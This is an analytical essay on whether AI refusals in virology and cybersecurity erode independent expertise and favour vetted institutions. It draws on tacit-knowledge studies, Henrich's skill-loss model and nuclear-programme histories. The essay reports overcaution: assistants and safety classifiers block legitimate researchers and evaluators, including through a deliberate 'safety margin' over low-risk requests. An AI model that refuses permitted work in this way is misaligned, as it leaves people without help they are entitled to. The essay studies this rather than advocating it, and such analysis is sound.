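# Whether AI refusals shrink public expertise in dual-use fields and concentrate it in institutions

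## The claim, its steps and the terms it uses

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT decline many requests about virology, toxicology, computer intrusion and other subjects where the same knowledge can protect or harm people. During 2026, both companies set up programs that restore part of this help to users who verify their identity. One worry is that this arrangement will gradually leave fewer people skilled in these subjects outside governments, AI companies and approved firms, while those inside keep their skills and gain new tools.

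AI companies already draw such a line between insiders and outsiders in cybersecurity. Suppose a software company employs its own testers and also pays outsiders who report flaws in its product (a "bug bounty"). In December 2026, one of its testers and an unaffiliated researcher each ask Claude to turn the same flaw into a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Both have the company's permission. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, help with exploit development requires Red Team Access, a tier only organisations can apply for. The highest tier open to individuals is Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. So if the company has approval, its employee can expect an answer and the researcher can expect a block. Individuals also cannot apply for the Red tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity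 suite, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, relaxes its refusals only for users who have that tier.

### Knowledge, experts and refusals

Exploits are a case of dual-use knowledge, which can serve both protective or scientific work and serious harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape immunity. Both would ask the same question, so the assistant cannot tell from the wording who is asking or why.

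A refusal policy is a developer's set of rules for which requests its AI will not answer in full, together with the training and filters that enforce those rules. Policies differ in breadth. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of refusals in biology, contrasts developers that refuse whole categories of biological content with developers that permit more and risk letting dangerous details through. Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign, for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026. It set out to block the prohibited class and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses) and exploit development. It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk class as a "safety margin" against mistakes.

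Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that is legitimate by the standard the study in question states. The choice of standard matters for harmless requests that fall inside that margin. A researcher who asks whether the user meant well counts blocking such a request as an over-refusal, while Anthropic regards it as the policy working as designed. Two studies can therefore report different over-refusal rates for the same model without either being wrong.

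Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and pass on in documents. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain through practice or from other practitioners and cannot fully write down. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes the term "tacit knowledge" from Collins and applies it to unwritten, hands-on laboratory skills that are hard to acquire outside professional settings. Tacit knowledge becomes explicit to the extent that a model can put it into a written answer. Wybitul cites a study by Götting and colleagues as finding that leading models have more tacit knowledge than 94 per cent of expert virologists.

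Uplift is how much more a person can do on a task with AI help than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses the word for beginners who attempt expert work at a computer, and treats specialised expertise and tacit knowledge as a historical barrier to biological weapons. Uplift is different from expertise, which is the skill a person still has without the assistant. Every effective refusal reduces uplift because the user does the task with less help, but it is much harder to tell whether it also reduces expertise.

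An independent expert is a person with working skill in a field who does not need permission from a government, AI developer or approved organisation to practise it. A self-employed malware analyst qualifies, but a virologist whose work requires a licensed laboratory does not, even if they are free to publish. Under this definition, an analyst who comes to rely on a hosted assistant becomes less independent if the assistant's developer decides which analyses it will support, even though the analyst has lost no skill.

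Vetted access gives users who pass identity or organisational checks fewer refusals or a more capable model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's scheme as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its users don't need a developer to approve each request, so it is the most obvious way around both refusals and vetting.

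### How a request meets a refusal

A model refusal is a refusal that the AI model itself writes after reading the request. Models learn to refuse through training. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes the usual method: developers show the model examples of good responses, then have reviewers rank pairs of answers, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer, which for some requests is a polite refusal. A provider filter is a separate classifier, run by the developer, that blocks or reroutes a request regardless of how the model would have responded. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that watch for protected tasks and harmful output. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell software developers to distinguish between the two, and say that Anthropic prioritised robustness when first tuning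 the filters, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the sequence for a request to Claude Fable:

1. A classifier checks the request, along with everything else the model would read, including uploaded files and search results. A passage in an attached paper can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing sensitive.
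2. If the classifier flags nothing, Fable reads the request. It then answers, or writes a refusal of its own.
3. If the classifier flags offensive security work, the app runs the request again on an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged biology goes to Claude Opus 5. A notice tells the user which model answered, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.
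4. The weaker model has safeguards too, and may also block the request. The user can then rephrase it or, for defensive security work, apply for vetted access.

Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, are blocked outright and not passed to a second model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, in software built on Claude, a classifier can stop an answer halfway through, and a blocked request fails unless the developer has set up a retry on another model. OpenAI used a similar arrangement early in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent other suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity.

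A user loses less when a request is rerouted to a weaker model than when it is refused. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert questions, and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7 per cent. This is only a rough guide to the drop between models, because the exam covers academic subjects in general and the gap in exploit writing may be far wider. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives a clearer case in biology, where a flagged virology question to the newer Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 5, which does not reroute biology at all. The virologist misses the improvement but keeps roughly what Anthropic offered before Opus 5.5 came out.

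It also matters whether users know that a model has restricted its help. A user who sees a notice can look for help elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may take it for the best available and learn the wrong thing. Anthropic first planned to hide one set of Fable's restrictions from users, those on help with developing advanced AI models, but reversed the decision after AI researchers and developers protested.

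### Six steps from refusal to concentration

The claim that refusals shrink public expertise and concentrate it in institutions is a chain of six steps.

1. Refusals fall on legitimate users outside institutions.
2. Those users practise less, or fewer newcomers join them.
3. Books, colleagues, forums and other models do not make up the loss.
4. Skill that people do not practise or pass on decays.
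5. People in approved institutions keep the help.
6. Society loses oversight or defence, and power concentrates.

The first step is the least contested. Anthropic has written that it knew its biology filters would block legitimate users, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates. Agreement on this step does little to support the other five. If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent.

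Much of the dispute is about whether researchers whom an AI refuses can use another model instead. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that limits on who may use AI cannot work, because free open-weight models trail the leading American models by only a few months. If he is right, a blocked researcher can download another model, and the claim fails at step 3. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, agrees that a team running its own model escapes the provider's refusals, but says this takes hardware that can take months to obtain and specialists whom most security teams do not employ. A large firm can get these more easily than a lone researcher can. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the leading commercial models have no adequate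 substitute. Their own survey of research on language processing gives some reason to doubt this, since more than half of the papers published from 2023 onwards used at least one open-weight model.

An assistant that refuses withholds text, which mostly carries explicit knowledge. That knowledge survives in libraries whether or not anyone reads it, but tacit knowledge disappears when practitioners retire without successors. Refusals can erode this tacit skill only indirectly, by leading people to practise less or never to start. Such an effect is easier to imagine in computer security, where practice happens at a keyboard and an assistant can take part in all of it, than in virology, where a beginner needs a laboratory far more than a chatbot.

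Some of the feared consequences can occur without every step in the chain. Dong and colleagues observe that filters restrict researchers in the affected sciences while access to unfiltered models "remains limited to large corporations". These are steps 1 and 5, and together they produce unequal access even if nobody's skill declines. Oversight can also suffer without any loss of skill. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

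### Less than what?

"Shrinks" implies a comparison, which writers on the subject often leave unstated. It could mean that expertise outside institutions is smaller than it was before AI assistants, or smaller than it would be if assistants answered everything. Refusals can cause a shortfall in the second sense even if the public has more expertise than it did before assistants.

The shortfall is easier to believe in than a fall below *B*. If assistants teach well, a person they refuse to teach learns less than that person might have. But refusals can push expertise below its earlier level only if AI has displaced the older ways of learning. In 2020 a beginner learned to analyse malware from books, courses, forums and more experienced friends. If all of these are still there, a beginner whom assistants refuse can still learn as much as one could in 2020. Suppose, however, that a forum for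 security questions empties because assistants now handle the routine nine-tenths of what people used to ask. Nobody is then left on the forum to answer the remaining tenth, which the assistants refuse.

Dong and colleagues found that nearly half of the language-processing papers published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. This shows heavy use of hosted models in one field, but it is weak evidence of displacement. Many of those researchers were studying the models themselves, and a count of models in papers doesn't measure whether researchers stopped learning from colleagues.

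Power can become concentrated without either kind of loss. If outsiders remain as capable as they were in 2020 while approved institutions gain a great deal from unrestricted models, the gap between them still widens. Finding that independent experts are as skilled as ever would therefore resolve the worry about lost expertise but not the worry about power.

A rival hypothesis is that refusals preserve skill, because people who cannot hand over the work must do it themselves. In the symbols above, *R* would be greater than *F*. El Touny regards refusal mainly as an exercise of power and a barrier to knowledge, but records a case that fits this hypothesis. Google's Gemini declined to complete a learner's assignment and offered to explain the task and suggest references, which El Touny judged to encourage self-learning. Gemini left the learner with a way forward, whereas a provider filter may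 leave only a notice, and that difference may decide whether skill is preserved. The hypothesis is more plausible for an experienced analyst, who can finish the job unaided, than for a newcomer who does not know where to begin. If it holds generally, the people at risk of losing their skill are those inside approved institutions, whose assistants still do the work for them.

### Which evidence bears on which step

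| Kind of evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of how often AI refuses legitimate requests | Step 1 | What blocked users do next |
| Reports from blocked experts | Steps 1 and 3, by showing where people turned | How common their experience is |
| Experiments on learning and working with AI | Step 2, or the rival hypothesis | Whether the results carry over to dual-use fields |
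| Models and measurements of skill loss | Step 4 | Whether refusals interrupt practice at all |
| Histories of fields that governments restricted | Steps 2 to 5 together | Whether an assistant's refusal acts like a law or a closed programme |
| Terms of vetted access | Step 5 | How much those admitted gain from it |
| Arguments about oversight, defence and power | Step 6 | Whether the earlier steps occur |

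## Models and measurements of how skills are lost

Step 4 of the chain, the decay of skills that people neither practise nor pass on, mainly concerns tacit knowledge. How much it matters depends on how much working knowledge is never written down and how fast people lose it once they stop using it.

### Why some skill resists writing down

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the physical chemist Michael Polanyi used bicycle riding to show why written rules cannot replace practical skill. A cyclist who tips to the left steers left, and the sharpness of the turn needed to restore balance falls with the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state that rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi concluded that such skill passes from person to person by example, and that a craft disappears if nobody practises it for a generation. He cited Stradivari's violins, which later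 makers failed to reproduce even with microscopes and chemistry.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure spread from one laboratory to the next. Many physicists had thought such a laser impossible, because an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc at that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced one in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. The case suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory's laser worked.

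Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Many failed after a first visit and had to go back. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

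In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes one detail the articles left out. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because the inductance (opposition to a changing current) of a long wire would stop the laser from firing. People who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. Circuit diagrams don't show the length of wires, so people who worked from one stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Often the experts did not know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the electrodes had to be machined precisely. A British team found this impossible, while an American team successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

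Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian team told Collins that articles never contain enough information for someone else to repeat the work. Collins acknowledged that a new, experimental field was unusually favourable to his argument. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the first laboratory to follow it still began by telephoning the authors. The study is good evidence that this skill spread through personal contact, but weaker evidence that no document could have conveyed it.

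*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that did not reach the Western scientists.

Some of this tacit knowledge has since become explicit, and Collins can now explain the problem with the wire in a few sentences. An AI assistant shown a photograph of the bench might spot the long wire. If so, a refusal would withhold information that no article of the time contained. A learner without expert colleagues would lose more from that refusal than from a missing textbook chapter.

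### How a small pool of learners can lose a skill

The survival of a skill also depends on how many people there are to learn from. The anthropologist Henrich (2004) turned this idea into an equation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, and argued that Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool because isolation had left them too few people to learn from. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

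In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a pool of *N* people. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to imitate. Learners who copy the same person get different results, and β measures the spread. A few surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment. Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the highest values in repeated samples. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak.

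The change in average skill from one round of learning to the next follows in four steps.

1. If the peak of the skill distribution is at *a*, the average skill is *a* + 0.577β.
2. The best of *N* people can expect a skill of *a* + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore ahead of the average by β ln *N*.
3. The average copy differs from the best person's skill by −α + 0.577β.
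4. Adding the lead of the best person to the average copying error gives the change in average skill:

Change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Copying losses pull the average down. A larger pool pushes it up, because it is more likely to contain someone exceptional. Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners at which the two balance:

Threshold *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 616 people. The table shows the change in average skill for pools above and below it.

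| Learners (*N*) | ln *N* | Change in average skill per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.52 | +2.09β |
| 2,500 | 7.82 | +1.40β |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | +0.48β |
| 500 | 6.21 | −0.21β |

Halving the pool always lowers the change in skill per round by the same amount, 0.69β. A field of 5,000 still improves after being halved, only more slowly, while a field of 1,000 goes from improving to declining. The pool size below which skill declines depends heavily on how hard the skill is to copy, rising from about 83 people when α/β is 5 to about 4,550 when it is 9. Small groups can therefore keep or even improve their simple skills while losing their difficult ones. Decline need not end in total loss, since people may settle on a simpler technique that their numbers can sustain.

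### Where refusals could enter the equation

Refusals could affect the same quantities as in Henrich's model, although he wrote about spears and canoes. *N* is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be larger or smaller than the population of any one place. Refusals would lower *N* if newcomers gave up. They could also lower it without anyone leaving, if people with vetted access stopped exchanging methods with those without it. Splitting a pool of 1,000 people into two groups of 500 would put both below the threshold of 616.

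A split alone would therefore hurt insiders as much as outsiders. Skill would concentrate in institutions only if insiders had a further advantage, such as an unrestricted assistant that made expert work easier to copy. If the assistant lowered their α from 7β to 6β, their threshold would drop to about 227 people, and the 500 insiders would improve while the 500 outsiders declined.

Refusals affect α, the loss in copying, less directly. An assistant that explains a technique well reduces this loss, while one that refuses leaves it unchanged. For α to rise above its level before AI, learners must also lose some older source of help, such as an active forum. In the equation, raising α by a tenth, from 7β to 7.7β, raises the threshold from 616 to about 1,240 people, so a field of 1,000 would start to decline even if it lost no members.

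Assistants that answer everything could do harm by reducing β. If everyone receives the same explanation and stops experimenting, results vary less, and fewer learners surpass the people they copied. Refusals might then protect a field by forcing its members to work out their own methods. This would extend the rival hypothesis, that refusals preserve skill, to whole communities.

The equation cannot forecast what will happen in computer security or virology. Henrich gave no measured values of α and β even for stone-age crafts, and hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. His toolmakers also had no written records. A security researcher can copy a published program perfectly, so the model applies only to knowledge the program doesn't contain, such as where to look for a flaw or why an attack has failed.

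### Objections to the model

One objection in the anthropologist Dwight Read's 2006 critique of Henrich's model was that real learners cannot find and copy the best practitioner in an entire population. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replied that assuming they can worked against his own conclusion, because learners who copy less skilled people lose skill more easily. A more realistic model would therefore produce decline in larger populations too.

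Read also thought the required values of α/β were implausibly high. Henrich answered with a hypothetical archery class. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. Henrich set α at 120 and β at 20, a ratio of 6. According to the equation, the best student should score about 180 and beat the master. In a class of ten, the best student should score only about 88, and the skill would decline as each year's best student became the next teacher.

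The example is less reassuring than it looks. If β is 20, only about a third of the class would score between 20 and 40. For most of the class to score in that range, β would have to be closer to 10, which doubles the ratio to 12 and raises the threshold from about 227 archers to about 91,000. A modest error in estimating the spread of students' scores can therefore change whether the model predicts that a field of several thousand people will keep its skills or lose them.

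Read's alternative explanation was that people may sensibly choose a less effective tool because it is quicker to master. Henrich objected that a learner cannot know how long a skill takes to learn if nobody nearby practises it. A newcomer deciding whether to take up a specialised field faces much the same problem. Read replied in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that models of this kind contradict the data from hunter-gatherer groups.

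The philosopher Krist Vaesen tested the model under more cautious assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and found that it largely held up. He was more critical in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), where he, Collard and colleagues argued that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill in simulations where people learn only from their parents. The effect also disappears when people copy whatever most others do.

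Henrich, Boyd and colleagues responded in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. They also cited field studies in which children first learn from their parents and later turn to more successful people. This dispute matters less for dual-use fields, because few people learn them from their parents and beginners can often find out who the leading practitioners are. Copying the majority is a more realistic worry, for instance if most people in a field adopt the same standard tool.

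Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model treats a person's skill as fixed once they have copied it, whereas research on expertise finds that practice improves it. A shrinking group could therefore make up for its lost talent by training harder. A smaller field might keep its level of skill if refusals lead people to do more of the work themselves, but if refusals discourage practice, the field would lose both people and the training that could make up for their absence.

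The two sides also disagree about the evidence. Vaesen and colleagues pointed out that bone points are simple to make, and that Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which the hardest skills should be lost first. They also counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for complex tools, and only two found the predicted link. But Collard, a member of their team, had earlier led a study that supported the link. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups.

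Henrich and colleagues replied that most of the negative studies used census figures, which count the members of a group but not the outsiders they learn from. In his own 2006 reply, Henrich scored each society by its most complex food-getting tools and used climate to predict the score. Tasmania scored 7 against a prediction of 27.4. The Tiwi, who live on islands that had little contact with northern Australia, scored 6 against 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt, who kept in contact with the same mainland, came close to their predicted score. These are only a few cases, and Henrich chose the scoring method himself, but they suggest that contact with outsiders matters more than group size.

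In laboratory experiments, researchers don't have to guess who learned from whom. According to Henrich and colleagues, volunteers who tied knots, solved jigsaw puzzles or built virtual totem poles did better in larger groups, and smaller groups were more likely to lose what earlier members had known. One experiment found no effect of group size. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that the number of people matters much less if a complex skill is defined as one with many interdependent parts, which fairly describes many software exploits.

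The model is a credible account of how losing contact with other practitioners could erode a difficult skill. It does not show that a fall in the number of practitioners usually has this effect, or how long the erosion would take.

### How fast firms forget

Economists have measured the speed of forgetting in factories, where records of labour and output go back decades. Firms usually need fewer hours of labour per unit as they gain experience. To allow for forgetting, researchers treat experience as a stock that can leak:

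Experience this month = λ × experience last month + this month's output

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated λ, the share of experience that survives from one month to the next, for the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The estimate was about 0.75, a loss of a quarter every month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3 per cent of its experience left after a year.

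Later studies suggest that skills are lost more slowly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same shipbuilding programme and put the loss at roughly 5 per cent a month, which would leave a little over half after a year. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, then rose after production slowed in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 per cent of its experience a month, or 39 per cent a year. The figures from the two industries are similar, and the earlier estimate of 25 per cent looks like an outlier.

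These figures describe organisations. A shipyard's experience includes the order of work, the layout of the site and knowing which colleague to ask, so it can decline even if each welder remembers how to weld. A self-employed malware analyst has few such routines to lose. The shipyard figures therefore don't show that an analyst's own skill shrinks by 5 per cent a month.

### How fast individuals forget

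The best-known summary of skill loss in individuals is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis that combined 189 results from 53 articles. It measured loss in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores vary within a group. People lost almost nothing within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, that drop moves an average performer to about the 8th percentile of the original group.

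Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed. Both findings are worrying for fields such as malware analysis, where the work is mostly mental and a small mistake can spoil the result. But the figure of 1.4 is for people who stopped practising altogether, many of them soon after learning the task. An analyst with 15 years' experience would probably lose skill more slowly. People also tend to relearn a lapsed skill faster than they first learned it.

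The meta-analysis is strong evidence for step 4 in individuals, but it does not show whether refusals stop people practising. When an assistant declines one task in ten, a user who does that task by hand keeps practising, while one who abandons it begins to forget. For the other nine tasks, the user risks losing skill by letting the assistant do the work.

### How a profession lost a delivery technique

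In obstetrics, a safety rule removed the practice while leaving the textbooks in place. A breech baby lies with its bottom or feet towards the birth canal, and delivering it vaginally takes manual skill that doctors and midwives learn under supervision. The Term Breech Trial (Hannah and colleagues, 2000) randomly assigned 2,088 women in 26 countries to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth. In the caesarean group, 1.6 per cent of babies died or suffered serious harm soon after birth, compared with 5.0 per cent in the vaginal birth group.

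Rietberg and colleagues (2005) found that the share of Dutch breech babies born by caesarean rose from about 50 to 80 per cent within two months of the trial's publication. Deaths among these babies fell by about half, but the change also left trainees with fewer vaginal breech births to learn from. In 2006 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists softened its earlier advice against planned vaginal breech birth, but added that most doctors would still prefer a caesarean because expertise in the vaginal technique was diminishing.

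The loss of skill had by then become a reason to continue the restriction that caused it. It also left hospitals less prepared for women who arrive too late in labour for a caesarean. Similarly, if AI refusals reduced the number of competent outsiders in a dual-use field, developers could cite the shortage as a reason to reserve their help for institutions. Historians have raised a related concern about nuclear weapons designers who can no longer test their designs.

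The skill survived in France and Belgium, where many hospitals still offered vaginal birth to carefully selected women with breech babies. Goffinet and colleagues (2006) followed more than 8,000 women with breech babies in the two countries. Death or serious harm to the baby was about as common after a planned vaginal birth (1.60 per cent) as after a planned caesarean (1.45 per cent). Because doctors chose which women to accept, the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial. But it suggests that centres which kept practising also kept their competence and could in principle teach others.

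The breech case is the closest of these examples to a refusal policy, but the restriction was much tighter. Obstetricians need patients to practise, and a change in guidelines removed most of them. A refusal removes help with a task but usually leaves the task itself available. The profession's skill is also harder to measure than the number of caesareans. The College's remark reflects professional judgement, and the Dutch figures record what doctors did, without testing what they could still do.

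### What carries over to dispersed amateurs

Unlike obstetricians, amateurs in computer security can create their own opportunities to practise. To stay good at finding flaws, they can install an outdated program on a spare computer and attack it. An amateur biologist, who needs a laboratory, has fewer options. If refusals cause skill to decay among security amateurs, it will probably be by making them less willing to practise, since they will still be able to.

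Amateurs are more vulnerable to losing skills in other respects. An employer can pay for refresher training, pair a novice with an expert before the expert retires, and notice when only one person still understands a system, but a scattered community has nobody responsible for doing these things. Its members may also lack the personal contact with experts that Collins's laboratories depended on, so a forum or an AI assistant may be their closest substitute for a visit. If experienced members leave, the others may not realise which skills have gone until they need them.

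Security researchers' geographical spread offers some protection against losing skills, as long as they stay in touch. French and Belgian hospitals preserved a technique that others had largely given up, and a security community that crosses borders can recover a lost method in the same way. The protection is weaker if the same few AI developers restrict the same tasks in every country. Even then, one group that keeps practising, with an open-weight model or without AI, could preserve the skill if newcomers can find the group and learn from it.

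## Case histories from nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons designers work in a handful of state laboratories, and governments pay them to stay in practice and train successors. If skill can fade even under these conditions, less protected communities have more reason to worry about losing theirs.

### Could a weapon be uninvented?

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprints an argument that he and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi first published in 1995. They were answering the common view that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because so much about them is already in print. Their reasoning has four steps:

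1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, and it decays when they stop practising.
3. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody would be left who had it.
4. A country that still had every blueprint would then have to reinvent the weapon, because it could no longer simply copy it.

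The word "uninvent" overstates the last step. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a determined country could succeed again, but only with considerable effort, and they compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction. The third step is an untested forecast, and their evidence is mostly for the first and last steps.

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the extra people worked on the engineering, which had held more surprises than the physics. This shows that physics on paper was not enough to build a bomb. But as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit rather than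 tacit knowledge, from metallurgy and engineering.

They also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers were using computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said these still left out important physics. They were pleased if a program predicted the force of an explosion to within 25 per cent. For the rest they relied on judgement, which took a newcomer about five years to develop to a useful degree and perhaps ten to develop fully. One designer had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up.

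Designers had a motive for saying that their work required judgement, since this was an argument against a nuclear test ban, which threatened that work. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computing specialists also did not claim that their programs were sufficient, though they had the most to gain from saying so. A more serious limitation is that most of the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to simple ones.

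One interviewee estimated that there were about 50 good American nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. In Henrich's model, a group that small can keep a skill only if α, the loss in copying, is less than about five times β, which measures how much learners' results vary. Yet American designers kept improving their weapons for decades. Salaries, apprenticeships and regular tests may have made up for the small numbers. The skill may instead have been easier to copy than the designers said, but this seems less likely given how long the training took.

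### What later programmes had to work out again

If documents were enough to build a nuclear weapon, countries that obtained them should have built one much faster than the first country did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared how long each programme took to reach its first test.

| Country | Start to first test | What its designers had to work from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | No predecessor |
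| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but no veterans of Los Alamos |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Veterans of Los Alamos and a manual they compiled from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No known earlier design |
| China | About 1955–1964 | General Soviet training and some papers that Soviet advisers left behind |

The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the American bomb but ended up repeating much of the original work. When the head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had expected to run all its atomic research, including work on reactors, with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

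These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The length of a programme also depends on its budget, its urgency and the time it takes to produce the nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not separate these from the time spent on design. They also acknowledged that every overseas programme seems to have succeeded at its first test. If the skill were as local as a strong version of their argument implies, some of those first tests should have failed.

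The Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, is a clearer case because it did not have to produce its own material. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written and still failed in their first two tests. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried designs different from those of Los Alamos. Its failures show that reading about one weapon doesn't equip people to invent another, but they leave open whether the documents would have been enough to copy an existing design.

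Iraq bought advanced equipment and relevant software from Western companies and searched the open literature thoroughly, but still had no nuclear weapon by 1991. Analysts blamed a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also set the programme back in 1981. Dennis concludes from such cases that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it.

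MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves gave three reasons for caution. Anyone starting again would know that the task is possible, which the wartime physicists did not. Some of the skill would survive in neighbouring fields, such as civilian nuclear power. And a crude weapon might need less skill than the ones governments chose to build. The second reason matters most for other dual-use subjects. A country that lost all its malware analysts, for example, would still have programmers who could relearn much of the work.

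### What three newly trained physicists could design

The Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory ran in the 1960s, bears directly on the first premise. It was named after the unknown country that might be next to acquire the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified American documents, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. They began in 1964, Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

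The organisers tried to keep tacit knowledge out. The physicists had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give them hints. The work took nearly three years instead of the planned one. After the final briefing, James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that their weapon would have worked.

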